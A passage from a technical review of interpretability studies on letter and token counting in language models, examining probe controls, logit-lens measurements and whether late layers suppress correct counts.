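A probe has thousands of weights for each possible count, so it can sometimes memorise that "strawberry" goes with three without extracting any spelling information. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels, and compares its accuracy with that on the real task. The difference is called selectivity, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains. If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success could come from memorisation.

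Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, and they give four reasons for this. No word appears in both a probe's training set and its test set, so memorised labels don't help on the test. A new word made of several tokens is also a new combination of tokens. A token's identity number does not reveal its spelling. A linear probe without a bias term has little capacity to memorise.

Comparing a probe with a control task adds nothing when the probe is tested on whole words it has never seen. The control task gives each word a random label, so nothing the probe learns from "strawberry" helps it with a new word, and any probe would score at chance.

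Early runs by Acharya and colleagues show how much a probe's score can depend on how words are split between training and testing. With a pool of about 100 words, split at random, their probe for the most frequent letter in a word scored 100% on Qwen3-8B. When they kept the test words out of training, it scored 35.8%, compared with 30.9% for always giving the most common answer. With a pool of 6,000 words and the test words again kept out of training, it scored 84.5%, against a baseline of 25.6%. These runs also differed in other ways, but the perfect score clearly came from memorisation.

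The argument about new combinations of tokens is weaker, because familiar tokens such as "izing" offer the same shortcut for counts as they do for last letters. If "berry" is a token, a probe can learn from "blueberry" and "cranberry" that "berry" adds two r's, then apply that to "strawberry" without decoding any letters. Datta and colleagues kept training and test tokens separate only for the probes on individual tokens, so their 90% result for those probes is better evidence that the probe decodes spelling than their 80% result for words.

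### Word length and other shortcuts

Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe can use length to predict letter counts in words it has never seen, without having memorised anything. Control tasks don't detect this, because their random labels are unrelated to word length. Datta and colleagues argued that their probes did not need a test for memorisation, but they did not test for shortcuts of this kind.

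A comparison with a nuisance floor would have been such a test. For the per-letter probes, that floor could be well above chance. In a dataset with equal numbers of words containing zero, one, two and three r's, guessing gives 25% accuracy. A predictor given only whether a word contains an r would get every zero right and guess among three counts for the rest, for a total of 50%. If it also used the word's length and got half of the remaining words right instead of a third, it would reach 62.5%. An accuracy of 80% would be 17.5 points above that floor, compared with 55 points above chance.

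A baseline that includes which letters a word contains would be too strict for testing whether a model encodes letters, because that information is part of the word's spelling. It is appropriate for testing the stronger claim that the model encodes counts.

Acharya and colleagues measured such a floor for their counting task. In the original version of the task, a predictor that used a word's length and its set of letters reached 67.6%. Unlike Datta and colleagues, they trained one probe for all letters, reading from the answer position. With three worked examples in the prompt, a probe did better than that predictor on the activations of only 2 of 16 models.

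This happened because they had balanced the dataset by the true count, and a letter that occurs three times usually needs a long word, so word length helped to predict the count. They then built a version in which every count was equally common at every word length, but two other shortcuts remained. About half of the questions with the answer three asked about e, so the letter in the question also helped to predict the count. The number of repeated letters, meaning a word's length minus its number of different letters, predicted it even better, because a word with no repeated letters can only have counts of one.

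In the final version, every word has between six and nine letters and exactly two repeated letters by that definition. The letter in the question is always one that occurs once in some words of that length, twice in others and three times in others. For example, "little", "letter" and "eleven" all have six letters, four of them distinct, but contain one, two and three e's respectively. Knowing the length, the number of repeats and the queried letter does not help to tell them apart. The table shows how well each shortcut predicted the count.

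| | Original task | Lengths balanced | Final task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 31.1% | not given | 27.1% |
| Word length | 43.9% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Number of repeated letters | not given | 59.4% | 27.1% |
| Letter in the question | not given | 46% | 22.2% |
| Nuisance floor | 67.6% | 61.1% | 40.4% |
| Models above the floor | 2 of 16 | not given | 14 of 16 |
| Best result above the floor | 9.4 points | not given | 25.9 points |

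The set of letters in a word still predicted the count to some extent, which left the floor at 40.4%. The best probe was right 66.3% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probe beat the floor in all 16 models. These results are solid evidence that the answer position contains information about the requested count beyond the shortcuts, though the probe makes many errors in recovering it.

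About half of this signal remains when the sentence does not ask for a count, and 78% to 86% remains when that sentence ends with "The answer is". The models may relate the letter to the word without being asked to, or the probe may respond to something else that correlates with the count in these words.

Removing shortcuts from the data matters for another reason, which Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, sets out with a short derivation. Let T be 1 if a text has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, let N be the same for a nuisance property, and consider two probes with the scores

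s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

The second probe gives every text with T = 1 a score of at least 1 and every text with T = 0 a score of at most α. Both probes therefore separate the two groups perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish which one a researcher has trained. They still differ, because changing N while T stays fixed changes only the second probe's score.

Klein tested how much this matters using biographies of surgeons and nurses, with a training set in which gender was correlated with occupation. Of the probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B, 65 were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Editing only the gender of the person described shifted these probes' occupation scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between surgeons and nurses. When gender and occupation were uncorrelated in the training data, the most accurate probes showed little net shift.

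For letter counts, this suggests that a probe trained on ordinary words may partly measure word length, even if its accuracy is well above the floor. Training on a set like the one with "little", "letter" and "eleven" should make the probe rely less on length. Klein did not study letter counting, so how much letter-count probes rely on length is unknown.

### Comparing the two gaps

The representation-output gap is nearly 50 points in Datta and colleagues' experiments. On Acharya and colleagues' final counting task, it averages 10.5 points in the three smallest models and 10.1 in the three largest. On a related task, counting the different letters in a word, it is about 14 points in both groups. The gap doesn't change reliably with model size on either of these two tasks.

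Gemma-2-9B appears in both studies and is one of the three largest models in the second, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the contrast. The experiments, however, differ in nearly every respect.

| | Datta and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues, final task |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | One for each letter | One for all letters |
| Main position of the probe | Last token of the word | Answer position |
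| Possible counts for the probe | Zero upwards, depending on the letter | One to three |
| Words | No control for length or repeated letters | 405 words, matched for both |
| Probe's training set | Over 1,000 words per letter | About 530 examples in total |
| Probe accuracy | Above 80% in most layers | At most 66.3% |
| Worked examples for the model | None | Three |
| Model's possible answers | Any token | Ten digits |

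Most of these differences tend to make the gap larger in the first study. Its probes were given the letter, had more training data per letter, and could use shortcuts that the second study removed. They also read from the word, before any information could be lost on the way to the answer position. Subtracting 33% from 80% therefore compares performance on two different tasks. The probe has to predict how many r's a word contains, while the model has to infer from the sentence that it should count, identify the letter, and output a digit.

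The lack of worked examples may also have lowered the models' accuracy. Acharya and colleagues found that without examples, larger models often continued the sentence instead of answering, so they measured the models' own answers only with three examples in the prompt. They add that small models have the most trouble meeting the demands of an answer format, so the format may account for part of those models' gap.

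This explanation can account for only part of the failure in the first study, because its models mostly answered 1, 2 or 3. The instruction-tuned models received an ordinary question and the start of a reply, such as "The number is", and still scored around 40%. However, a prompt can elicit a digit without making clear that the digit should depend on the word, and three worked examples would help make that clear. Repeating the experiment with examples would show how much of the gap remains.

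Even in the second study, the probe gets many more labelled examples than the model does. A 10-point gap could therefore arise partly because the probe has learned to use the activations in a way that the model has had no occasion to learn.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

It may seem more convincing to look at single prompts and count those on which the probe recovers the true number and the model prints another. But if the probe is right 80% of the time and the model 33% of the time, and the two are unrelated, the expected share of such prompts is

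0.80 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.54

The model is wrong on 67% of prompts and the probe on only 20%. If their errors were unrelated, the probe would be right while the model was wrong on more than half of all prompts. Even if they were related, the share would have to be at least 47%, so a long list of such cases adds no information beyond the two accuracies.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, checked this for a different task, counting the items in a list such as "[the, quick, brown, fox]". They ran seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 520 lists of 3 to 15 items and trained probes on the last layer at the answer position. For OLMo 2-32B, the probe was right on 96.2% of the lists and the model on 30.2%. Multiplying the probe's accuracy by the model's error rate gives a prediction that the probe is right and the model wrong on 67.1%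 of the lists. The observed figure was 66.5%. The prediction was within 2 points of the observed figure for all seven models.

The argument therefore relies on the lists that each model got wrong. The probe recovered the true length of 85% to 96% of these lists, whereas always guessing the most common length would have been right for 11% to 26%. A second probe, trained to predict the number the model printed, was right for only 40% to 76%. So when the model answered wrongly, the last layer's vector still contained the list's length, often in a clearer linear form than the model's own answer. This is stronger evidence than the number of mismatches, but it is about lists, whose items are separate words in the prompt.

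Datta and colleagues report that the letter count is decodable whether the model's answer is right or wrong. They take this as evidence that the model has the answer but fails to express it. But a model that used the decodable count should do better on words for which the count is easier to decode. Their finding fits at least as well with a model that ignores the count and always prints "1", since it would be right or wrong regardless of how well the probe does on words with a given count.

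A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model's output logits lack the count. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample, restated here for letters. Suppose a word contains either one or three r's. The logit for "1" is always 0, and the logit for "3" is −2 when there is one r and −1 when there are three. The model always prints "1", so it is wrong on every word with three r's, while a perfect probe of its final vector is right on all of them. Yet a probe could read the count just as reliably from the logit for "3".

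The same work expresses this as an inequality. Let Z be the true count, R the final vector, S the logits of the possible answers and Ẑ the printed answer. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal observer who knows R. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Comparing a probe with the printed answer covers two steps at once: from the vector to the digit logits, and from the logits to the printed digit. To separate them, a researcher can train a second probe on the digit logits alone. If it does as well as the probe on the vector, the count has reached the logits, and the model fails because the wrong digit's baseline logit is too high. This could easily happen in models that nearly always print "1".

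### A computed count or copied letters

A probe at the answer position might also recover a count that the model never computed, by working it out from information that attention heads copied there. According to Acharya and colleagues, *Decodability is not computation* (Grewal, 2026) reports such a case in arithmetic. A baseline given only the problem's input predicted the result nearly as well as a probe on the model's hidden states. When the input alone is enough, the probe's success is not evidence that the model computed the result.

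*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that the last token of a prompt can carry traces of the input, including parts that the calculation does not need. It uses word problems in sets of ten copies that differ only in the last digit of one number. A probe trained on the differences within these sets recovered the digit at the last token with 79% to 88% accuracy on average in three models, even for kinds of problems that were not in its training data. An ordinary probe reached 12% to 27%. In one model, the first method also recovered a number from a sentence unrelated to the problem, and it recovered the name of a colour in that sentence with at least 99% accuracy.

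If such traces of each letter reach the answer position in additive form, a linear probe for r can add up the r's, as in the "strawberry" example. A single probe for all letters cannot do this as easily, because it must use the same weights for prompts about r and prompts about s. The 66.3% that Acharya and colleagues report is therefore more informative about the requested count than the higher figures from single-letter probes.

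A probe can also decode a quantity that the model does not use as a step towards its answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that extracts digits of numbers in different bases. Linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities one would expect from a step-by-step calculation. But interventions on the model indicated that the inputs reached the output largely by separate routes, and that the decodable quantities did not serve as the expected steps. The model may still do arithmetic at the output, but not in the order the probes suggested.

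*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. It cautions that working out what the presence of this information implies still takes care.

### What a convincing probe study would include

To show that a model encodes the requested count, a study would need words like those in the final task of Acharya and colleagues, where word length, repeated letters and the letter in the question do not predict the answer. It would also need to report the probe's accuracy and the nuisance floor separately for each count, because a probe that easily recognises one r but confuses two with three could still have a high average accuracy.

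The training and test sets should share no words or tokens. Some letters should appear only in the test questions, so that the probe cannot succeed by learning a separate rule for each letter. Neither study tested whether a probe trained on questions about r, s and t also recovers the number of n's when the question is about n. If it does, the answer position probably contains the requested count in a form common to different letters.

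Simple controls can catch other errors. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge social situations, retrained its probes on shuffled labels and on activations compressed to 64 numbers, and compared them with a classifier given only the words of the text. For letter counting, the equivalent classifier would be given only the identities of the word's tokens. If it matched the probe on new words, the model's activations would have contributed little to the result.

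A study should test the model and the probe on the same words, prompting the model both with and without worked examples. It should also vary the number of labelled words used to train the probe. A probe that needs hundreds of words to outperform the model supports a weaker conclusion than one that needs ten. A further probe on the digit logits would show whether the count is missing from the output or only too weak to change the printed digit.

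Comparing the probe's mistakes with the model's would also help. If the model relies on the same information as the probe, it should print "2" more often for words with three r's when the probe predicts two than it does for other words with three r's. Such a match would be evidence of a link between the decodable count and the answer, which accuracy alone cannot provide, but it would still be a correlation, since the same words might be difficult for both. To find out whether the count affects the answer, a researcher has to change the activation that contains it and rerun the rest of the model.

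## Whether late layers suppress the right count

Besides using probes, Datta and colleagues identify a few MLP blocks and attention heads in the last two layers that they think promote a simpler answer over the right one. They call these components negative circuits. Most of their evidence for this comes from a method called the logit lens.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of a model

A model normally uses its unembedding matrix once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier. A researcher runs a prompt, takes the vector h at the answer position after layer ℓ, normalises it as the model would normalise its final vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W and applies softmax:

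lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens gives a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ. Applying it at each layer produces a series of predictions that ends with the model's real output. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training.

The lens can work because layers only add to the vector, so the final vector equals h plus everything the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If later layers add nearly the same vector to every prompt, the model may have learned to rely on it as a constant, and a reading that leaves it out can be misleading.

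They found large errors of this kind. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, because the lens systematically favoured some tokens. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returned the last input token.

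The lens is least reliable in early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that in a 12-layer model, the lens correctly predicted the next token of ordinary text 3.0% of the time after the first layer and 39.0% after the last. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the lens's top early-layer predictions hard to trust.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these errors. It first transforms the vector with a matrix A and a constant vector b, both trained separately for each layer, and then applies the logit lens:

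tuned lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. It doesn't use the right answers, so the tuned lens cannot learn the task from labels as a probe can. In the 12-layer model, the tuned lens raised accuracy after the first layer from 3.0% to 9.0%. The later Jacobian lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), replaces the remaining layers with one matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which that matrix leaves the vector unchanged.

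Datta and colleagues used the ordinary logit lens. Their main claims concern the last two layers, where the lens skips little of the model's computation, so its errors in early layers matter less. But the logit lens can also fail in late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well two lenses recovered answers about geography near the end of a Qwen model, and the logit lens scored 0.002 while the tuned lens scored 0.576. When the logit lens fails like this, a sudden change in the last layer may come from the lens and not from a change in what the model represents.

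The lens can also miss a count because the count has little effect on the scores computed from the digit rows of the unembedding matrix. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that, on another counting task, probes recovered the count almost perfectly from vectors on which the lens was right at most 23.4% of the time.

### The probability gap

To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues define a probability gap:

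gap = P(observed answer) − P(correct answer)

The observed answer is the one the model finally gives. Suppose a word has three r's and the model answers "1". If the lens shows probabilities of 20% for "1" and 15% for "3" before the last layer, the gap is 5 percentage points. If the final probabilities are 50% and 20%, the gap has grown by 25 points, to 30.

In each layer, they read the lens before the attention heads and again before the MLP block, so the change between two consecutive readings comes from either the attention heads or the MLP block. The table shows how much probability they say each part suppresses on average.

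| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, second-to-last layer | about 4% | negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| MLP block, last layer | about 8% | about 7.5% |

They report a similar profile in the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models and in the instruction-tuned versions. The effect varied a good deal between prompts, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean was mostly above zero.

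That range is less informative than it seems, because the averages come from about 100 prompts, all of which the model answered wrongly. A model prints its most probable token, so on these prompts the gap must be positive at the end. If the digits have almost no probability in the early layers, the gap also starts near zero, so it must grow somewhere. A model that had no information about letters and guessed digits at random would show the same growth on the prompts it got wrong. The measurement can show where the wrong digit gains its lead, but not that the right digit was ahead before.

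The lens can reveal an overridden answer. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied a classification task in which the labels of the worked examples in the prompt lead Llama-3.2-1B to a wrong answer. At layers 9 to 11, the lens's accuracy was nearly 100%, both with these examples and in a control condition. By layer 14, it was 0% with the misleading examples and 49% in the control. The right answer was clearly ahead and then lost its lead, and the control shows that a general fault of the lens can't explain the difference. Datta and colleagues report an average gap, but not how often the right digit was ahead at an earlier layer.

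The gap can also widen while the digits' probabilities relative to each other stay the same. The lens assigns probability to every token in the vocabulary, and before the last layer much of it may go to tokens that are not digits. Suppose "1" has 79% of the probability given to digits and "3" has 11%, both before and after the last layer. If digits receive a tenth of all the probability before the last layer and all of it afterwards, the gap grows from about 7 points to 68.

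Another reported figure suggests that something like this happened. Datta and colleagues write that the last layer raises the probability of the favoured answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. In the table, Qwen's last layer accounts for about 17 points. If these 17 points are the growth of the gap, and both figures describe the same prompts, the last layer must also have raised the probability of the right digit, though by less, about 13 points. The paper doesn't make explicit how the two sets of figures are related, so this is only one possible reading.

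Normalisation is a further complication, because it could let the last MLP block widen the probability gap without favouring any particular digit. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last MLP block of several models that add a large vector which the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The addition makes the final vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, including the differences between logits. This lowers the model's confidence without changing how it ranks the tokens. When such a neuron is less active, the differences grow. For example, doubling a lead from one logit to two raises the odds from 2.7 to 7.4.

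In their patching experiments, Datta and colleagues measured preference as the difference between the logits of the right digit and its rivals. This difference does not depend on how much probability goes to other tokens, so using it with the lens would solve the problem of the non-digit tokens. A study could also deal with normalisation by keeping the scaling factor fixed while measuring each component's effect, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons.

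### Suppression or a constant prior

Even if the last layers do push the model towards the wrong digit, they may not be suppressing the right one. A component suppresses the right answer if it lowers that answer relative to other answers because the right answer is represented. The push could instead come from a constant prior, which favours the same answer whatever the true count is. The two can look alike on prompts that the model gets wrong.

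Suppose the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and that the evidence adds one unit to the logit of the right digit. For a word with three r's, the logits are then (0, 0, 1), and "3" leads with a probability of 58%. If the last MLP block then adds (3, 1, 0), as it does for every word, the logits become (3, 1, 1). Now "1" has a probability of 79% and "3" has 11%, so "1" has gone from trailing "3" by 36 points to leading it by 68. Yet the logit of "3" is still 1, and the block's contribution does not depend on the true count.

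For a word with a single r, the same push raises the probability of the right answer from 58% to 94%. A researcher who looks only at wrong answers never sees these words, so the block appears to suppress the right digit every time.

The next table compares this fixed push with a block that adds the same push and also subtracts 1 from the correct digit's logit. Each entry gives the logits of "1", "2" and "3".

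| True count | Evidence alone | With the fixed push | With the fixed push and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0) |

Both versions always print "1", so both are right a third of the time when the three counts are equally common. Qwen2.5-3B behaves roughly this way on letter counts, so its answers alone do not distinguish the two explanations. They are evidence against stronger suppression, however, because accuracy would fall below 33% if a block pushed the right digit well below the other digits for every count.

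Datta and colleagues explain the tendency to answer "1" as a learned prior towards low counts, which training probably reinforced because most letters occur only once in a word. Such a prior is enough to produce the wrong answers without any component that reacts to the right one. Their results for instruction-tuned models also fit this explanation. Most of these models alternated between "1" and "2" instead of habitually answering "1" like the base model, yet their late layers showed much the same profile as the base model's. This is to be expected if the late layers express whatever answer the model has come to favour.

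A fixed bias toward certain digits cannot explain the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, which are spread almost evenly over the digits. Its answer must depend on something in the prompt, perhaps the sentence template or some feature of the word unrelated to the count. The last MLP block could then be strengthening whichever digit already scores highest.

Both effects have known mechanisms. Stolfo and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons" in the last layer, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which models fall back on when they are uncertain. If "1" is more common than "3" in the training text, such neurons could favour "1" on any question the model cannot answer. Nobody has tested whether they do so in letter counting.

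*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "suppression neurons" at the end of GPT-2 models, which sharpen or calibrate predictions in general. Late components therefore lower leading candidates on ordinary text too, where this may well be useful. To link these components to miscounting, a study would have to compare their effect on wrong answers with their effect on right answers and on other kinds of prompt.

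### Measuring the difference

The direct test is to measure how much a component adds to each digit's logit at each true count, using every prompt, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Let c(j, n) be the average amount the component adds to the logit of digit j, relative to the other digits, on words whose true count is n. If the component applies a constant prior, c(3, n) is the same for words with one, two and three r's, whereas if it suppresses the right count, c(3, n) is lower for words with three. The words should also be matched for length and repeated letters, because a component that reacts to word length could otherwise seem to react to the count.

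Running this test on the last MLP block of Qwen2.5-3B would require little beyond the measurements Datta and colleagues already made, though their averages do not separate the true counts. A lower c(3, 3) would still be a correlation, but it would be much better evidence of suppression than a positive gap.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used a control of this kind when applying lenses to images. It measured how often "dog" scored above "cat" on the parts of images that contained dogs, then subtracted how often "dog" scored above "cat" on cats in images without dogs. Under the logit lens, "dog" often scored higher even on the cats until about layer 45, so without the subtraction, a general preference for the word "dog" would have looked like recognition of a dog.

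A second measurement tests whether the count can still be recovered from the output logits. In the table above, the fixed push leaves different logits for each true count, so a classifier trained on the logits for the three digits could recover the count perfectly, even though the model always prints "1". Similarly, in the earlier counterexample from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the model never prints "3", but the count can still be recovered from the logit for "3".

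With Z for the true count, S for the digit logits, R for the final vector and H for the remaining uncertainty, as before, the information missing from the logits is

H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

In the table, the fixed push loses no information about the count. When suppression exactly cancels the evidence, the logits are the same for every count. If the count can still be recovered from the vector, all the information about it is then lost between the vector and the logits, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

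This second measurement cannot replace the first. If a component subtracts two units from the right digit's logit instead of one, that logit ends up lower than it would otherwise be, and a classifier could use that to recover the count. So if the count can be recovered from the logits, it was not completely lost, but it may still have been suppressed.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also made this comparison, using a recall problem. Each prompt assigned a task to each of six names, and the model had to recall one name's task from 25 candidates. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B made 193 errors on the test prompts. On these, a classifier trained on the final vector was right 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the candidates' logits was right 18.1% of the time. These results give no sign that the final vector held more information than the logits. But the test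 was small, with 20 training examples per candidate, and could easily have missed a moderate loss of information between the two. No comparable result exists for letter counts.

Indirect evidence that late MLP blocks suppress an answer can fail a direct test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) inferred such suppression from indirect measurements on a task with the answers "short" and "long", then tested it by replacing the output of each MLP block in turn over 160 pairs of prompts. No single block had an effect close to the expected size, and the paper withdrew the conjecture. Two late blocks did have consistent effects, but the largest was specific to the answer "short".

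### A fixed wrong answer for repeated words

The most detailed study of whether late layers suppress the right count uses repeated words rather than letters. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times, separated by spaces. Each word was a single token, so the models did not need to know any spelling.

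Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8", and Llama-3.2-3B answered "14". Llama-3.2-1B kept answering "8" for lists of 8 to 15 words, while Llama-3.2-3B settled on "14" once lists reached ten words. The answers grew again on lists of more than about 30 words.

Venkatesh then used the logit lens to find where the wrong number becomes the leading one. In the three failing models, this happened between 85% and 93% of the way through the layers, always at an MLP block. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number stayed "12" through the attention heads of layer 14 and became "8" after the MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, "14" became the leading number at layer 22, "10" replaced it at layer 24, and "14" led again at the MLP block of layer 26.

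These readings only partly support the claim that the block overwrites a correct answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the block displaced "12", which was also wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, it displaced "10", the right answer for ten words, but "10" also led for lists of 11 and 12 words. With seven words, the same block changed a leading "6" into the correct "7". For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lens could not track the right answer because the model's tokenizer splits "10" into two digits.

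Venkatesh takes the number that the lens ranked first as evidence that the block's input does not depend on the length of the list. In Llama-3.2-1B, that number was "12" for every length tested from 7 to 15. But the probes in the same study recovered the length almost perfectly at that layer, so the input must have varied with the length even though the top-ranked number hardly did.

### Count or position

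The probe results could have another explanation. Venkatesh trained the probes for repeated words on 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15, leaving out one prompt at a time for testing. For Llama-3.2-1B, R² (the share of the variation in length that the probe explains) was −0.17 at the embedding and above 0.99 from the first layer on. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the count emerges during the model's computation.

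In these prompts, each additional apple moves the last token one position later, so the number of apples equals the last token's position minus a constant. A probe could therefore succeed by reading the position, or anything else that grows steadily with prompt length, even if the model had not counted the apples. With thousands of weights and only 12 training prompts at a time, a probe has many ways to fit such a trend.

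The embedding result does not help decide between these explanations, because the last token's embedding contains neither the count nor the position. That token is the same in every prompt, so a probe on its embedding can only predict the average of the lengths it was trained on. With 13 prompts, this gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17.

Adding varying amounts of text before the list would separate the two quantities, as would varying the number of apples in a list of fixed length. Venkatesh tested the models on several lists of the second kind, replacing one or more apples with bananas, but did not run the probes on them. When the list had nine apples and a banana in fifth place, all five models answered wrongly. Qwen2.5-3B output "10", the number of words in the list. This model does not simply report the length, because it output "0" when every word was "banana".

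### What removing the block changes

Ablation gives more direct evidence about the MLP blocks. Venkatesh replaced a block's output with zeros and, in Llama-3.2-3B, separately with its average output on lists of different words. The table gives the models' answers after each change.

| Length of list | Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 set to its average |
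|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the block corrected none of the wrong answers. The model still output "8" for lists of 9 to 11 words, so other components must also push towards that number. The model had been right for a list of eight words, but removing the block made that answer wrong. Removing the block therefore changes the output but does not uncover a correct count.

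The last column better supports the idea that the model has a usable count. With the average output in place, Llama-3.2-3B was right for three of the six lengths and off by one for the others. This is about as precise as the probe at the last layer, whose R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about one word. Evidently, something that varies with the length of the list can reach the output when the block's usual contribution is absent. It is unclear whether this is a count of apples or the length of the list, for the same reason as with the probes.

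This result fits a constant prior better than suppression. The block makes "14" the leading answer for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, and the format seems to activate it. When Venkatesh separated the ten words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly. The block had raised "14" by 1.75 logits relative to "10" with spaces, but lowered it by 2.1 to 4.1 logits with the other separators. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, commas corrected the answer in one experiment but not in another.

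The wording of the question mattered too. Of five phrasings tried on Llama-3.2-3B, two led to the right answer, two to "8" and one to "14". Under one of the successful phrasings, the block still pushed towards "14" by 1.06 logits, not enough to change the answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, repeating "cat", "the" or "X" instead of "apple" also gave "8", whereas repeating the digit 1 or 0 gave the correct "10". Venkatesh used a single prompt for most conditions, so these patterns may not hold for other wordings.

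Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is one of the two Qwen models that count repeated words correctly, so its last layers can pass on a correct count. Yet in the experiments of Datta and colleagues, it nearly always answers "1" when asked for a letter count. If its last layers suppress the right count, they must do so for letters but not for repeated words. A simpler possibility is that the evidence for a letter count is weaker by the time it reaches those layers, so a general preference for "1" determines the answer.

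### Longer lists and larger models

Fixed wrong answers also occur in much larger models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in increasingly long sequences. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length, at a median of 50 items, and then collapsed. Beyond that point, many wrong answers were round numbers that did not depend on the true count, as a constant prior would produce.

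Other wrong answers still carried information about the true count. Of the 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so adding 100 would correct most of them. This model reasons before it answers, so the error may have arisen in its reasoning text rather than in its late layers.

Dai and Fan also trained linear probes on six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, using sequences short enough for the models to count, and then applied the probes to longer sequences. In the early layers, the predicted count still rose with the true count, though more slowly. In the last layer of all six models, it fell as the true count rose. A constant prior cannot explain this by itself, because adding the same vector for every prompt would shift the predictions without reversing their trend. Some of the reversal may come from using the probes outside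 the range they were trained on. It is also uncertain whether the models use the information these probes detect, since changing that part of the final token's vector almost never changed the answer.

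## Whether the output layer can read the count

In readout misalignment, the digit rows of the unembedding matrix barely respond to the part of the final vector that holds the count, so a model can print the wrong digit even if no late component suppresses the right one. Garcia makes the fullest case for this in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, mostly with experiments in which Qwen3-8B counts things mentioned in a passage, and to a lesser extent with letter counting.

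### What it takes to read a count

A linear probe can recover a count from a single direction. Suppose the final vector is

h = c·u + v

where c is the count, and u and v are two fixed directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. A probe with the weights u gives back c. The model has a harder job, because it must turn this one number into a separate logit for each digit, with the right digit on top. The following rows would do it:

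w(k) = k·u − (k²/2)·v

The logit of digit k is then

L(k) = kc − k²/2 = c²/2 − (k − c)²/2

The term c²/2 is the same for every digit, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The rest is largest when k = c. For a word with three r's, the logits of "1" to "4" are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. For a word with one r, they are 0.5, 0, −1.5 and −4. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) includes an explicit construction for the same kind of conversion, from a single number to a separate output for each value.

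If every digit row is at right angles to u, the term kc disappears and L(k) = −k²/2 for every word. A model choosing among the digits 1 to 9 would then always print "1", although a probe would still recover c perfectly.

The count also has no effect if every row has the same component along u, because it then raises all the digit logits equally. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*. A change in the vector leaves the probabilities unchanged if and only if its dot product with each row, after subtracting the average row, is zero. For nine digits, this means that at most eight dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional vector can affect which digit the model chooses.

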